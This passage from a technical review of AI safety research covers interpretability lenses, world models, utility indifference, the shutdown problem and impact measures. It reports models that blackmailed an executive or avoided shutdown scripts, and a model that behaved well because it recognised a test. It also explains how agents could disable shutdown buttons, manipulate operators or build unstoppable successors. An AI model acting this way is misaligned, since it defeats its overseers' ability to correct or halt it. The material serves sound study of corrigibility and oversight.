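The Anthropic researchers mostly studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step like this, swapping that step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of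 the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Editing a large language model therefore often has the expected effect, but much less reliably than editing the Othello network.

Auditors have already learned things from the lens that the models' outputs did not show. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the model ignored them in its reply, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. It did not try in any of 180 runs, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the components for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Evidently, it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

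However, the part of the activations that the lens can read accounts for at most 10% of their variance, and the model can act on information without going through that part. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readable part. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might also bypass the readable part, so the absence of worrying words there is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, an auditor could find the word "backup" while the file agent considers a folder, correct it, and leave untouched a habit of deleting folders with that kind of name.

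The lens also returns separate words instead of statements. From "finance", "needed" and "delete", a reader cannot tell whether the model expects the finance team to need the folder or has ruled this out. Quantities are even harder to read. When the researchers tested whether one swap would carry over to several questions, it worked best for countries and poorly for number words. This is a problem for any proposal that depends on telling whether the model puts a risk at 3% or 5%.

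### A street map that fails on detours

A model can predict well and still have a poor world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so a program that picks columns at random and stores nothing about the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Very different positions allow the same next moves, and the legal moves only start to differ many moves later, so testing one move at a time barely tests the world model. Testing for legal moves in Othello has some of the same weakness. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that even a network with a single layer plays legally about 95% of the time.

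Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer sequences. They used New York taxi data to generate routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. They then trained three networks to predict the next turn: one on shortest routes, one on shortest routes from maps with altered street lengths, and one on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and probes could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

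Their first test compares two partial routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are valid after both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk network scored 0.50. A second test checks whether the network distinguishes partial routes that have reached different places. The shortest-route network found only 20% of the continuations that should tell two such routes apart, while the random-walk network found nearly all of them.

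The detour test shows the practical consequence. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination. The table gives the share of journeys that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
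| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The street map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the map of Manhattan.

Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) overturned that conclusion with a study of the network's internals. The researchers averaged the random-walk network's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. These directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The researchers could also change the taxi's represented location by editing the activations. When they replaced the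 direction for its current intersection with the direction for another intersection next to the destination, the network chose the right final turn in 93% of scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections. They also tested transitions, which the Othello probes had not covered. Given a position and a legal move, a linear probe identified the next intersection 89% of the time.

The network made navigation errors despite having a good map, and Beckmann and colleagues traced most of them to how it tracked its position. The directions that represent some 4,500 intersections are crowded into a small part of the activation space. Late in a long journey that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the direction for another intersection can become the strongest. The network then takes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection.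 When the researchers reinforced the correct position after every move, success with 75% detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the score on the test of equivalent routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This removed only some of the errors, so poor position tracking may not be the whole explanation. Still, an inspector could find an accurate map in a network and be wrong to trust the network's answers.

That defence doesn't apply to the two networks trained on shortest routes, where the same method identified only 13% and 17% of intersections. The difference matters for predicting the effects of interventions. Shortest-route data never show where a pointless turn would lead, because the driver never makes one, whereas a random walker turns every way for no reason, so the data show what follows each turn. Human text and company logs mostly record people acting for reasons, as drivers on shortest routes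 do. The comparison is loose, because text also contains accidents, experiments and instructions, but it suggests that predictions will be worst for actions that sensible people rarely take. Safety proposals often need predictions about those actions.

### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a second example of accurate prediction without understanding. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of their orbits, without the theory of gravity that Isaac Newton later developed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that can predict planets' positions has also learned Newton's theory. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions in solar systems outside its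 training data.

They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should learn this easily, since force depends only on them, but this one predicted the forces badly. The researchers next trained it to predict the strength of the force in many solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find a law that fit its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the predicted force varied with cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. Each of five samples produced a different law, all meaningless. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities.

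A network can predict orbits this well without learning one general law. Each sequence contains the planet's earlier positions, so a collection of rules for continuing different kinds of curve can give nearly perfect answers. A similar shortcut works in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

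These tests measure what a network learns from a little extra training, so they cannot rule out that it contains the true state in a form that training failed to use. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi network also groups intersections by their legal moves, even though it distinguishes nearly all of them. A network can therefore group intersections by next moves and still have an accurate map. But retraining a text predictor to predict harm is the same procedure as retraining a network to predict force, and a state that the new training cannot reach is of little use for that purpose.

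### Asking the model what would happen

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could simulate text games, in which a program tracks objects and their properties and updates them after each action. They gave GPT-4 a state and an action and asked for the next state. They judged the model impressive but still too unreliable to replace the game's own code.

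GPT-4 is now several generations old, and developers have since begun to train models specifically as simulators. One such model, Qwen-AgentWorld, predicts how software will respond to an agent's actions, including the text that a command line would print. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports others' findings that training on recorded transitions makes simulators substantially more accurate, though the gain depends on how complex the environment is and how much of the relevant behaviour the data cover. Adding reinforcement learning improves them further. For the file agent, such a simulator might predict very well which files a folder will contain after a deletion, but this doesn't show that it can predict whether the finance team will miss a deleted file next month, since no command's output contains that information.

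Scores can also overstate how useful a simulator is, because many evaluations measure how closely the predicted text matches the real text. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a close match does not guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in the predicted state as in the real one. For example, a simulated directory listing might be correct except for the date a file was last opened, and an agent might use that date to decide whether to delete the file.

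Errors accumulate when a simulator runs on its own output. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent and permanent, the simulation has an 82% chance of still being correct after ten steps and a 36% chance after fifty. Real errors are neither independent nor always permanent. The taxi network often recovers from errors in tracking its position, because it also uses its record of recent positions. But long sequences led it into situations that its training had hardly covered. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination farther away, so that the network had to evaluate longer continuations of the same routes, its score on the test of equivalent routes fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Its activations still showed the correct intersection at the end of almost every original route.

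Such errors do the most damage when a planner uses the simulator to compare many plans, because the planner will favour plans whose results the simulator overrates. The errors are easier to catch when the model writes the simulator as a program, which people can test separately.

### What competent behaviour implies

The evidence so far comes from particular networks, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about any agent that is good enough at reaching goals, however its developers built it. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities are about interventions because they describe what happens if the agent takes the action.

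The theorem makes strong assumptions about the environment. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, the agent can observe its state completely, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and chooses its actions deterministically. It must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

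The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often archiving a folder causes a complaint. The agent may aim either for at most k complaints in 100 attempts or for more than k, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the likelier option. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at around k = 4, the probability must be near 4%. The investigator needs only the agent's choices, without any access to its activations. The resulting estimate P̂ satisfies

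|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer sequences of subgoals. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices place no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

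For rare events, a useful guarantee requires a large n. If the true risk is 4%, the formula guarantees an estimate within one percentage point only if n is at least 769, even for a perfect agent (δ = 0). An actual estimate may be much better than the bound, but with any finite n, the agent may have learned nothing about sufficiently improbable transitions, such as an unlikely disaster. The theorem also doesn't cover permanent harm, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. If deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible, no sequence of actions leads back to the earlier state.

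*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes two of the other restrictions by extending the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. This makes the theorem more relevant to agents like the file agent, which cannot see what the finance team is planning, although the estimates from randomised agents are worse.

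The theorem does not guarantee that the recovered world model is readable. It shows that the probabilities can be calculated from the agent's choices, but not where or in what form the network stores that information. The investigator must supply the list of states and be able to express goals in terms of them. For a board game, the result would be a large but intelligible table. For a company's files and the people who use them, nobody has the list, and a table of all possible combinations would be too large to read. The questions also work only if the agent sincerely pursues each goal it receives, which an auditor cannot assume of an untrusted system. Like the implicit reward of a tuned model, the table is calculated from behaviour by an observer, so correcting an entry in it would not change the agent's actions.

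## What does utility indifference need?

The file agent expects less utility if its operator halts it, so it has a reason to prevent the halt. Utility indifference removes that reason by adding a bonus to the agent's utility function that applies when somebody halts it. Designers set the bonus so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone halts it.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the idea with a guard who holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any sign of defection. The threat does not make a very capable AI behave, because the AI can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. An AI indifferent to the guard's decision would have no motive to do this.

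### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the scenario into a problem about utility functions. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they study the crudest intervention, a shutdown button. The designers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a utility function U_S that rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

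- the agent shuts down if somebody presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent a press;
- it has no incentive to cause one;
- it builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- in all other respects it maximises U_N.

They think penalties for deception or for blocking the button don't solve the problem. An agent that still gains from staying on has an incentive to search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They consider it a mistake to run such a search even if it is likely to fail, so they want an agent that never has that incentive.

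Simply switching from U_N to U_S when somebody presses the button also fails. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will accept losses elsewhere to make a press less likely if the utility of shutting down is too low, or more likely if it is too high. In the second case, an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm so that its operators press it.

### The correction term

Utility indifference balances the two cases with a correction θ. Soares and colleagues use a variation on Armstrong's technique, in which the agent acts, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and acts again:

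U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + θ if somebody does

θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

Both expectations depend on the agent's first action. θ adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected utility is then E[U_N | not pressed] whether or not the button is pressed, so the probability of a press drops out of the calculation and the agent will not give up any utility to change it. Once somebody has pressed the button, no later action can affect θ, so the agent picks whatever scores best under U_S, and shuts down.

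Suppose the file agent expects U_N = 10 if it finishes its work and U_S = 1 if it shuts down properly. The chance of a press is 0.5, and disabling the button reduces utility by 1. Without a correction, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and disabling it has an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. The correct θ is U_N − U_S = 10 − 1 = 9. The table shows how the agent's choice changes with θ and adds a third option, in which the agent presses the button itself, which also reduces utility by 1.

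| θ | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 11.5 | 9 | 12 |

An agent that estimates θ at 6 instead of the correct 9 disables the button, even though its correction term is two-thirds of the right size. If it estimates θ at 12, it presses the button. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if its estimate is between 7 and 11, within 2 of the correct value.

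That margin comes from the utility the agent loses by interfering. If disabling the button lost it 0.1 instead of 1, the largest tolerable error would be 0.2. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that rough values may suffice while manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, but the values must become more accurate as that loss shrinks. Software that could cancel a halt with one command would lose almost nothing by interfering. The correction, θ, must also change as events change the agent's prospects. If an agent that starts out indifferent then wins a lottery, it has more to lose from a shutdown, so θ must rise.

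*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows the same sensitivity in simulation. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, the public presses a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. The agent can spend some of its capacity on lobbying for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied what an electric car earned after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5, and it stopped lobbying only at 2.0. Nobody could be expected to guess that number in advance, so the agent has to calculate the correction itself.

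Even a perfect correction only neutralises the effect of the button press. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an agent that makes a trivial gain by avoiding the button, because it can reuse the button's hardware. Under a simple version of utility indifference, the agent takes the gain and people lose control over it. If the gain is exactly zero, the agent is indifferent and the theory doesn't determine what it will do. The human could decide ties, but Carey notes that shutting down would then always tie with the best alternative. The agent would have to ask about everything, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

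### What the construction takes for granted

The agent must have a utility function that designers can write and edit, and its planner must choose by that function. The designers also need to write U_S, the utility function for shutdown. This is hard because, for example, an agent that controls heavy machinery may endanger people if it simply stops. Soares and colleagues assume that U_S is available and admit that this is unrealistic.

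The world model has to supply two expected utilities, one for the future with a button press and one for the future without. These must be the agent's own expectations, because using an outsider's estimates, even if more accurate, would leave the agent with whatever incentive its own estimates create. The world model must also identify the press as a definite event. In the formal treatment, the press is a known subset of the possible observations. In an office, somebody has to decide whether a press includes an operator pulling out a network cable, or an email asking the agent to finish early.

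### Failures with perfect parts

The construction meets the first requirement on Soares and colleagues' list but fails the fourth completely. Suppose the file agent writes a clean-up script that will run on its own. Making the script obey the halt command takes a little longer and lowers U_N by 0.01. Without that feature, the script would keep deleting files after a halt, lowering U_S by 1,000. The agent leaves the feature out to avoid the 0.01 loss, because θ rises as E[U_S | pressed] falls and the agent therefore expects full compensation for the damage. The proof holds however small the gain in U_N and however large the damage.

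The other failure arises because the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues illustrate it with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The file agent could similarly gain by arranging a halt for every folder that turns out badly, if necessary by causing damage that alarms the operator. It would also gain by removing anything that triggers a halt after good results. These incentives violate the second and third requirements, which the correction seemed to satisfy.

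Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem but that the successor problem was harder, because it follows from the compensation itself. They reported that Armstrong's own version avoids the successor problem, but that the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles. They left open whether a solution would have to abandon utility maximisation.

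### Repairs and their conditions

Holtman kept the framework and argued that part of the successor problem comes from how Soares and colleagues modelled the agent. Their agent's utility function is outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman's agent stores its reward function inside the simulated world and has an incentive to preserve it, including the part that makes the agent stop. When the shutdown button is pressed, the agent computes the correction as the difference between the total discounted reward it would expect under the normal reward function and the total it would expect under the shutdown one. In the car factory simulation, the agent no longer lobbied at all.

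The corrected agent still neglected equipment that it would need only after a button press. It would not give up one car to stop a process that would later destroy its ability to make electric cars. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent following the shutdown reward could not achieve a minimum score. The penalty made the agent protect the equipment and stopped it from building a second petrol-car line that ignored stop signals. But it does not cover a subsidiary that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. For such cases Holtman expects that a capable agent will want to keep control of its subsidiaries anyway, so the fourth requirement rests partly on an assumption.

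One simulated variant used only 90% of the correction. Even without the extra penalty, it avoided building the unstoppable line, but it began to lobby a little. An agent that is exactly indifferent to a press doesn't prepare for one, so any agent that does prepare also cares when the press comes.

Holtman proves that the corrected agent obeys in a large class of simulated worlds, under three conditions. The agent must always have a best action that leaves its reward function intact. Rewards must not depend on which agent is using the reward function, and nothing else in the world may react to which reward function the agent holds. The first condition fails in a world where a cat offers the agent extra cars for deleting its correction. The agent accepted when offered six cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering the reward function, it accepted only when offered just over 5,000 cars, though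 Holtman warns that such a large penalty also makes the agent easy to blackmail.

The button needs protection too, since the agent disables it whenever doing so yields even 1% more cars. Holtman's agent is also all-knowing, because it predicts the future by running a copy of the simulated world. A real agent would have a learned model, and Holtman notes that the agent would have to discount plans whose outcomes the model predicts with little certainty.

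*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets three requirements that together ensure an agent benefits its operator in expectation. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down if someone requests it. It must keep the operator vigilant, meaning that the operator requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down leaves the operator, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline.

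They prove that utility indifference yields a weaker version of this under four conditions. Every instruction must have some chance of occurring, and stopping must never be harmful on average. The other two conditions are demanding, because every plan that is best assuming no shutdown request must leave the operator vigilant and the agent able to shut down. The file agent's unstoppable script violates the last condition.

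They also analyse a repair that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, called causal indifference. The agent chooses the policy π that does best across two imagined worlds:

maximise over π: E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

R_N and R_S are the normal and shutdown utilities. The "do" means the request is set from outside, regardless of what the agent did beforehand. Because the agent always gives weight to the second world, where shutdown is requested, it prepares for a shutdown and avoids building successors that would ignore the request. The coin trick also stops working. When an intervention keeps the button unpressed, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the arm gains nothing.

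Carey and Everitt show that neither method gives the agent a reason to keep its operator informed. In their counterexample, manipulating the operator raises the agent's task reward and can stop the operator from requesting a shutdown they would have wanted. Under both methods, the agent chooses manipulation, which gives an expected human utility of −¼, while shutting down would give 0. Causal indifference also needs a more capable world model than the original scheme does, because the model must predict the effects of interventions. A model that learned from company logs, where operators mostly halt agents after something has gone wrong, could confuse the effects of a halt with those of whatever prompted it.

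### What a pretrained model can supply

The button event is the easiest part for a pretrained model to supply. The model can recognise a halt command in its input and answer questions about what the command does. It can also produce figures for the two expected utilities when asked, but these may not match what drives its actions. When interference reduced utility by 0.1, an error of more than 0.2 was enough to undo the correction.

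Language models lack the editable utility function that utility indifference needs. Utilities fitted to a model's choices only describe those choices, so adding θ to them would not change the model's weights. Gemma's preference vector does influence its choices, but it measures preferences among tasks described in a prompt rather than possible futures. An engineer would need to find where the network compares a future with a halt to one without, and be able to add a precise amount to the value of one of them.

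Experiments on shutdown suggest that current models may not make their decisions this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction outranked any other reduced it to 2%. A Google DeepMind team then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. These results fit a model that is unsure which instruction to follow at least as well as one that weighs the utility of two futures, because a clearer instruction reduces that uncertainty but doesn't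 change any incentive to avoid shutdown.

An absolute rule would avoid the need for balance. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, calls balancing the indifference near-impossible and suggests training AI systems to treat non-interference with the button as a duty that outweighs any amount of value. No θ is needed, because the agent can prefer that nobody presses the button. Barrington acknowledges that the difficulty instead lies in stating the duty without loopholes and instilling it through training. The objection to penalties applies here too, because an agent that prefers to keep running still has a motive to look for loopholes.

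### Indifference from the learning rule

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility (2016) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes it, the aim is an agent that does not resist when people modify its actions, for instance by making it shut down. For some agents that learn values, the learning rule can provide this without any stated utility function over futures. Q-learning, a standard method, shows how. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates its estimate of the action's value:

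Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate and γ discounts future reward. The update uses the best action available in s′, whether or not the agent takes it. Suppose the file agent opens the finance folder, where its best next action is worth 10. Half the time, an operator makes it wait instead, which is worth 2. Ignoring discounting and immediate reward, Q-learning still values opening the folder at 10. A rule that uses the action the agent takes would settle at 6, and the agent would then prefer an unsupervised folder worth 7.

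This works only if the training program records the interruption as a forced action. If a halt instead ends the run, no further reward follows, so the state after the halt is worth 0 and Q-learning also learns to avoid the operator. The designers must therefore still identify the button event, but they can specify it explicitly in the training program.

Reinforcement learning for language models usually scores whole attempts and has no Q table, so the trainers must decide how to score an interrupted attempt. Counting it as a failure teaches the model to avoid interruptions. If they discard it and score the remaining attempts relative to their average, the interrupted attempt in effect counts as average. As in the coin problem, the model then gains when somebody interrupts its worse attempts.

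### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

Elliott Thornley's proposal removes a different preference, the one between histories of different lengths. According to Thorstad, Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers some outcome in which the button isn't pressed to one in which it is will reliably try to prevent the press. Thornley therefore wants agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer tidying ten folders in an hour to tidying five, but has no preference between working for an hour and working for a day. If pressing the button only shortens the history, the agent has no reason to resist.

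In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this with a reward called DReST, which discounts reward for histories of the same length so that the agent learns to vary them. Their agents moved around small grids, collecting coins, and could step on a button that postponed the end of the game. Cullen and colleagues measured two things:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l), summed over the possible lengths l

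Usefulness = Σ P(l) · (coins expected at length l) / (most coins achievable at length l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent's policy produces a game of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each equally often has a Neutrality of 1, and one that picks the longer game 90% of the time has a Neutrality of 0.47. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. The training program only has to count time steps and coins, so none of this requires a utility function inside the agent or an estimate of θ.

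Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on Usefulness and still miss much of the available reward. In a game that offers one coin in its short version and ten in its long one, an agent that picks each version half the time and collects every coin in it has a perfect Usefulness of 1 but averages 5.5 coins. An agent that always extends the game gets ten. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Some of the loss is intended, since they want to prevent agents from postponing their own shutdown to collect more coins. But the agent also forgoes extra time that its operator would have willingly given it, and a file agent could often need that time for most of its job.

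The method could in principle apply to a language model, since trainers can record how long a run lasts and score the work done in it. They would have to provide many situations in which the model's choices affect when it stops, and the model would have to generalize from these to other kinds of situations.

### What training cannot guarantee

If designers build an exact correction into the utility function, the proof covers every action open to the agent, including ones nobody thought of. The correction also adjusts automatically when the stakes change. Training provides neither this coverage nor this adjustment. A trained file agent may leave the halt command alone in every test and still cancel it when a task matters far more than anything in its training, because no term in the network has to grow with the stakes.

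Carey and Everitt's definitions help identify what is missing. Full obedience is a condition on what happens under an intervention. If someone requests a shutdown, for whatever reason, the agent shuts down. Obedience "on distribution" requires only that the agent never fails to shut down after a request under its actual policy. An agent that makes sure nobody ever requests a shutdown satisfies this weaker condition. Test records can support the weaker condition, but full obedience also covers requests that the agent's behaviour may have kept from being made, which would not appear in those records.

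Researchers disagree about how badly a trained agent might behave in new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose 2023 argument Thorstad also examines, assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives optimal behaviour on the states covered in training. If one of these functions favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training data just as well. The new function favours staying on if the agent discounts the future only slightly. If there are many such states, most of the candidate functions oppose shutdown.

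Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that networks learn general features, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. This is a good reply to a claim about all new situations, and the way language models follow unfamiliar instructions supports it. It is less reassuring about shutdown, because operators most need an agent to obey when its training has gone wrong in a way nobody has noticed.

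## What do impact measures need?

Utility indifference deals with one event, the press of a button. An impact measure is meant to cover everything else that the file agent might disturb as it tidies, including losses that the author of its reward function forgot to mention. The designers keep the flawed reward function and subtract a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = r(s, a) − β · d(current state; baseline state)

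Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The baseline is the course of events that designers compare the agent's effects against, d measures the distance from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. Designers don't have to list the possible side effects in advance. The weight is supposed to separate them from intended effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains this with two examples. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. Walking around a vase takes only a little longer than walking through it, so the penalty for breaking the vase should outweigh the benefit of the time saved.

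The formula does not specify d. Some choices of d require probabilities for billions of facts about the world, while others require only a few learned value estimates.

### Comparison with a world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed the most demanding version. Their baseline is the world in which nobody succeeded in switching the AI on. To give that event a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI should act so that the future looks much the same whether or not the signal arrives.

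Taken literally, this is impossible, because any action moves countless atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each possible world w by a list V_w of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X) |

Armstrong and Levinstein think that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or even billions of variables, so that it could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. The designers have to choose the variables, but nobody has to measure them, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself. Nobody has to read its world model either, but that model must predict a great deal about the world both with and without the AI, and the penalty is only as accurate as these predictions. They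 worry that an AI able to modify itself might change how it estimates probabilities, which would change its penalty.

They are also uneasy about setting the weight. Designers could start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But one step might take the AI straight from inactivity to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting, since even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of later AI systems.

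### Keeping other states within reach

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the list of variables with the question of what the agent can still bring about. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor. If the agent is in state c and the baseline state is b, then

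d(c; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0 ), summed over all states s in S

Relative reachability measures the average loss of reachability. A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the difference in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, in which a box blocks the agent's path. However the agent moves the box, it cannot fully undo the move. Under the simpler measure, the agent took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner for good. Relative reachability penalised the corner more, because a box there rules out more future positions, so the agent took a slightly longer path.

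The file agent would incur only a small penalty for archiving a folder, since it can move the folder back, but deleting the only copy of a file makes every state in which that file exists unreachable. To calculate the penalty exactly, the agent would need to know how reachable every state is from every other. A drive with just 20 files, each either present or absent, has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect simulator to determine what would happen if the agent did nothing. They acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

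### Which baseline?

The simplest baseline is the starting state. But other people and processes change the world too, and this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent or undo those changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Agents with a relative-reachability penalty and this baseline took the sushi off the belt. An agent that manages files might similarly restore every draft that a colleague deletes.

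The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The baseline caused a problem in a second gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the measure keeps penalizing the agent for it. Under most of the measures tested with this baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

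Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized once for the rescue and has no reason to reverse it. But the comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the break is part of the new baseline. The fix is to simulate doing nothing for many steps after both the action and the alternative, then compare the results, which again requires a world model.

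Even with these simulations, an agent may have no incentive to prevent damage that its own earlier action will cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that must open its front door to go to the store, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They recommend returning to the baseline of inaction from the start, although that baseline produced the problem with the rescued vase.

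Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, a file agent that stops halfway through moving a database may corrupt the data.

### From future tasks to auxiliary goals

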